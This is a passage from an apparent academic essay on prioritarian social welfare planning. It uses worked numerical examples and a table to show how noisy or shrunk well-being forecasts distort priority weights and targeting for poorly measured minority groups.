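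Jabarian argues that avoiding uncertainty can lead to the wrong choice when a treatment has two stages. He represents a well-known medicine by an urn with 50 black and 50 white balls, and a new medicine by an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportions. The doctor draws twice, putting the ball back each time, and the patient recovers if the colours match. Drawing twice from the first urn gives a 50% chance of recovery. If a share p of the balls in the second urn are black, drawing twice from it gives a chance of

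p² + (1 − p)²,

which is never below 50% and is 68% if p is 0.8. Someone who avoided the new medicine simply because its probabilities were unknown would choose the worse option. A planner who worked out the range of overall chances would not make this mistake, because the lowest possible chance with the new medicine equals the chance with the old one. The objection therefore works against a blanket preference for known odds, but not against every form of caution.

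### Weights made from bad forecasts

A prioritarian planner needs to know how well off people are, but forecasts this poorly for some groups. The planner also needs a lot of information about each person. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, applies priority to lifetime well-being. Adler and Treich point out that economists often measure well-being by consumption alone, although health, leisure, happiness and social relations matter too. If a group's hardship is untreated illness, a planner who looks only at consumption will give its members too little weight.

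Researchers who simulate priority in practice often build the weights from forecasts. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, one set of weights is proportional to

e^(α × b),

where b is a person's percentile rank by risk of a bad outcome without help, from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest, and α sets the strength of the priority. If α is 2, someone at the 95th percentile has about 2.5 times the weight of someone in the middle. If poor records make that person look average, the extra weight disappears.

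The previous section's example shows how much this matters. Well-being has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in both groups, and shrunk forecasts give a person's noisy reading a weight of 0.8 in the majority and 0.2 in the minority. The planner wants to give someone at level u a priority weight of

e^(−0.25 × (u − 10)),

which is 1 for a person at 10 and 4.48 for a person at 4. (This comes from an increasing, concave g that, unlike the Atkinson form, also works for levels below zero.)

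The simplest way for a planner to calculate the weights is to treat each shrunk forecast as the person's exact level. This is the same as ex ante priority, even if the planner doesn't intend it, because a shrunk forecast is a person's expected well-being. An ex post prioritarian would instead average the weight over every level the person might have, given their reading. If errors are normally distributed, this multiplies the weight at the shrunk forecast by e^(0.25² × V / 2), where V is the variance that remains after the reading. The multiplier is 1.11 for the majority (V = 3.2) and 1.49 for the minority (V = 12.8).

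| Basis for the weights | Average weight, majority | Average weight, minority | Majority member at 4 | Minority member at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 1.65 | 1.65 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| Shrunk forecasts treated as exact | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.60 | 1.46 |
| Whole range of possible levels | 1.65 | 1.65 | 3.97 | 2.18 |
| Raw readings treated as exact | 1.87 | 12.18 | 5.08 | 33.12 |

A planner who treats shrunk forecasts as exact gives the minority about a quarter less weight than the majority, although the two groups are equally well off. This happens because the minority's forecasts cluster around 10, which makes its worst-off members look average. If the planner instead uses the whole range of welfare levels each person might have, the average weight is correct for both groups. But a minority member at 4 still gets less than half the right weight, and one at 16 gets 1.20 when full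 information would give 0.22. The planner knows that some members of the group are very badly off but cannot tell which, so the extra weight is spread across the group, including people who are not badly off.

The effect on who gets help can be large. Suppose the planner can raise the well-being of 100 of the 1,000 people by one point each, and chooses those with the highest weights. With full information, the planner would choose about ten of the 100 minority members, and those ten would have an average well-being of 3.0 beforehand. If the planner treats shrunk forecasts as exact, the expected number of minority members chosen is only 0.7, as in the clinic. Using the whole range raises this to about 3.5, because it has the same effect as deducting 1.6 points from each minority forecast and 0.4 from each majority one. The minority members chosen this way have an average well-being of about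 6.1, so many of them are not the members in greatest need.

Stronger priority would give the minority more places. If the weights fell twice as fast, so that a person at 4 counted about 20 times as much as a person at 10, about 11 minority members would get the benefit. If the weights fell four times as fast, about 38 would, nearly four times as many as with full information. How many places a poorly predicted group gets therefore depends partly on how strongly the planner favours the worse off, even when the group is no worse off than anyone else.

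Raw readings cause the opposite error. They give the minority more than six times the majority's average weight, mostly because a few members have extremely low readings. Some concave functions are especially sensitive to such readings. Cousins warned in 2021 that estimates of Nash welfare can be statistically unstable. Nash welfare ranks outcomes as the Atkinson form does when γ equals 1, so the weight is 1/u. A person with a reading of 0.1 would therefore count 100 times as much as a person with a reading of 10. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* raised its estimated utilities so that the lowest was 1. This limits the weights but also changes them, because the Atkinson form depends on where zero is.

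Using the whole range works only if the planner has the range right. Suppose the minority's true average is 7, but the planner has so little data on the group that it shrinks the readings towards the majority's average of 10. The minority's average forecast is then 9.4, and its average weight is 1.92 instead of 3.49. A planner that suspects such a bias could also allow for uncertainty about the group's average, which would raise the weight. It would have to judge how much uncertainty to allow for, and may have too little data on the minority to settle this.

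### Uncertain effects and well-off groups

Ex post priority also makes a planner more careful about actions whose effects are uncertain. Action C in the first section's table gives each majority member one point. It is forecast to take two points from each minority member, but actually takes 12. Suppose everyone starts at 15 and g is again the square root. The majority's gains add 114 to the prioritarian sum, and a certain loss of two points for each minority member would subtract 27. If the planner recognises that each minority member is equally likely to lose 12 points or gain 8, the expected subtraction more than doubles to 61, but this is still less than the majority's gains, so the planner goes ahead. The true loss subtracts 214, so a fully informed prioritarian would have rejected the action.

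If the minority is well off, giving priority to the worse off makes harming the minority easier to justify. Suppose minority members start at 100 and majority members at 25. In the prioritarian's total, the majority's gains from action C now add 89, and the minority's true losses subtract only 62. Even with perfect forecasts, a prioritarian would go ahead, while an equally well-informed planner who gave everyone equal weight would not. Many prioritarians would accept this, since the people who lose are still much better off than the people who gain.

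The extra weight that ex post priority gives to people whose welfare is uncertain also almost disappears at high levels of welfare. B, who might be at 9 or 41, had 22% more weight than A at 25. Someone who might be at 84 or 116 has only about 1% more weight than someone known to be at 100.

A well-off group can still have badly off members, and poor measurement hides them. Consider an example with the same noisy readings and exponential weights as before, but where the minority's average well-being is 20. The planner correctly shrinks each reading towards that average, so a minority member whose well-being is 10 gets an average forecast of 18. Even if the planner accounts for the whole range of levels that person might be at, their average weight is 0.22, compared with 1.20 for an equally badly off majority member.
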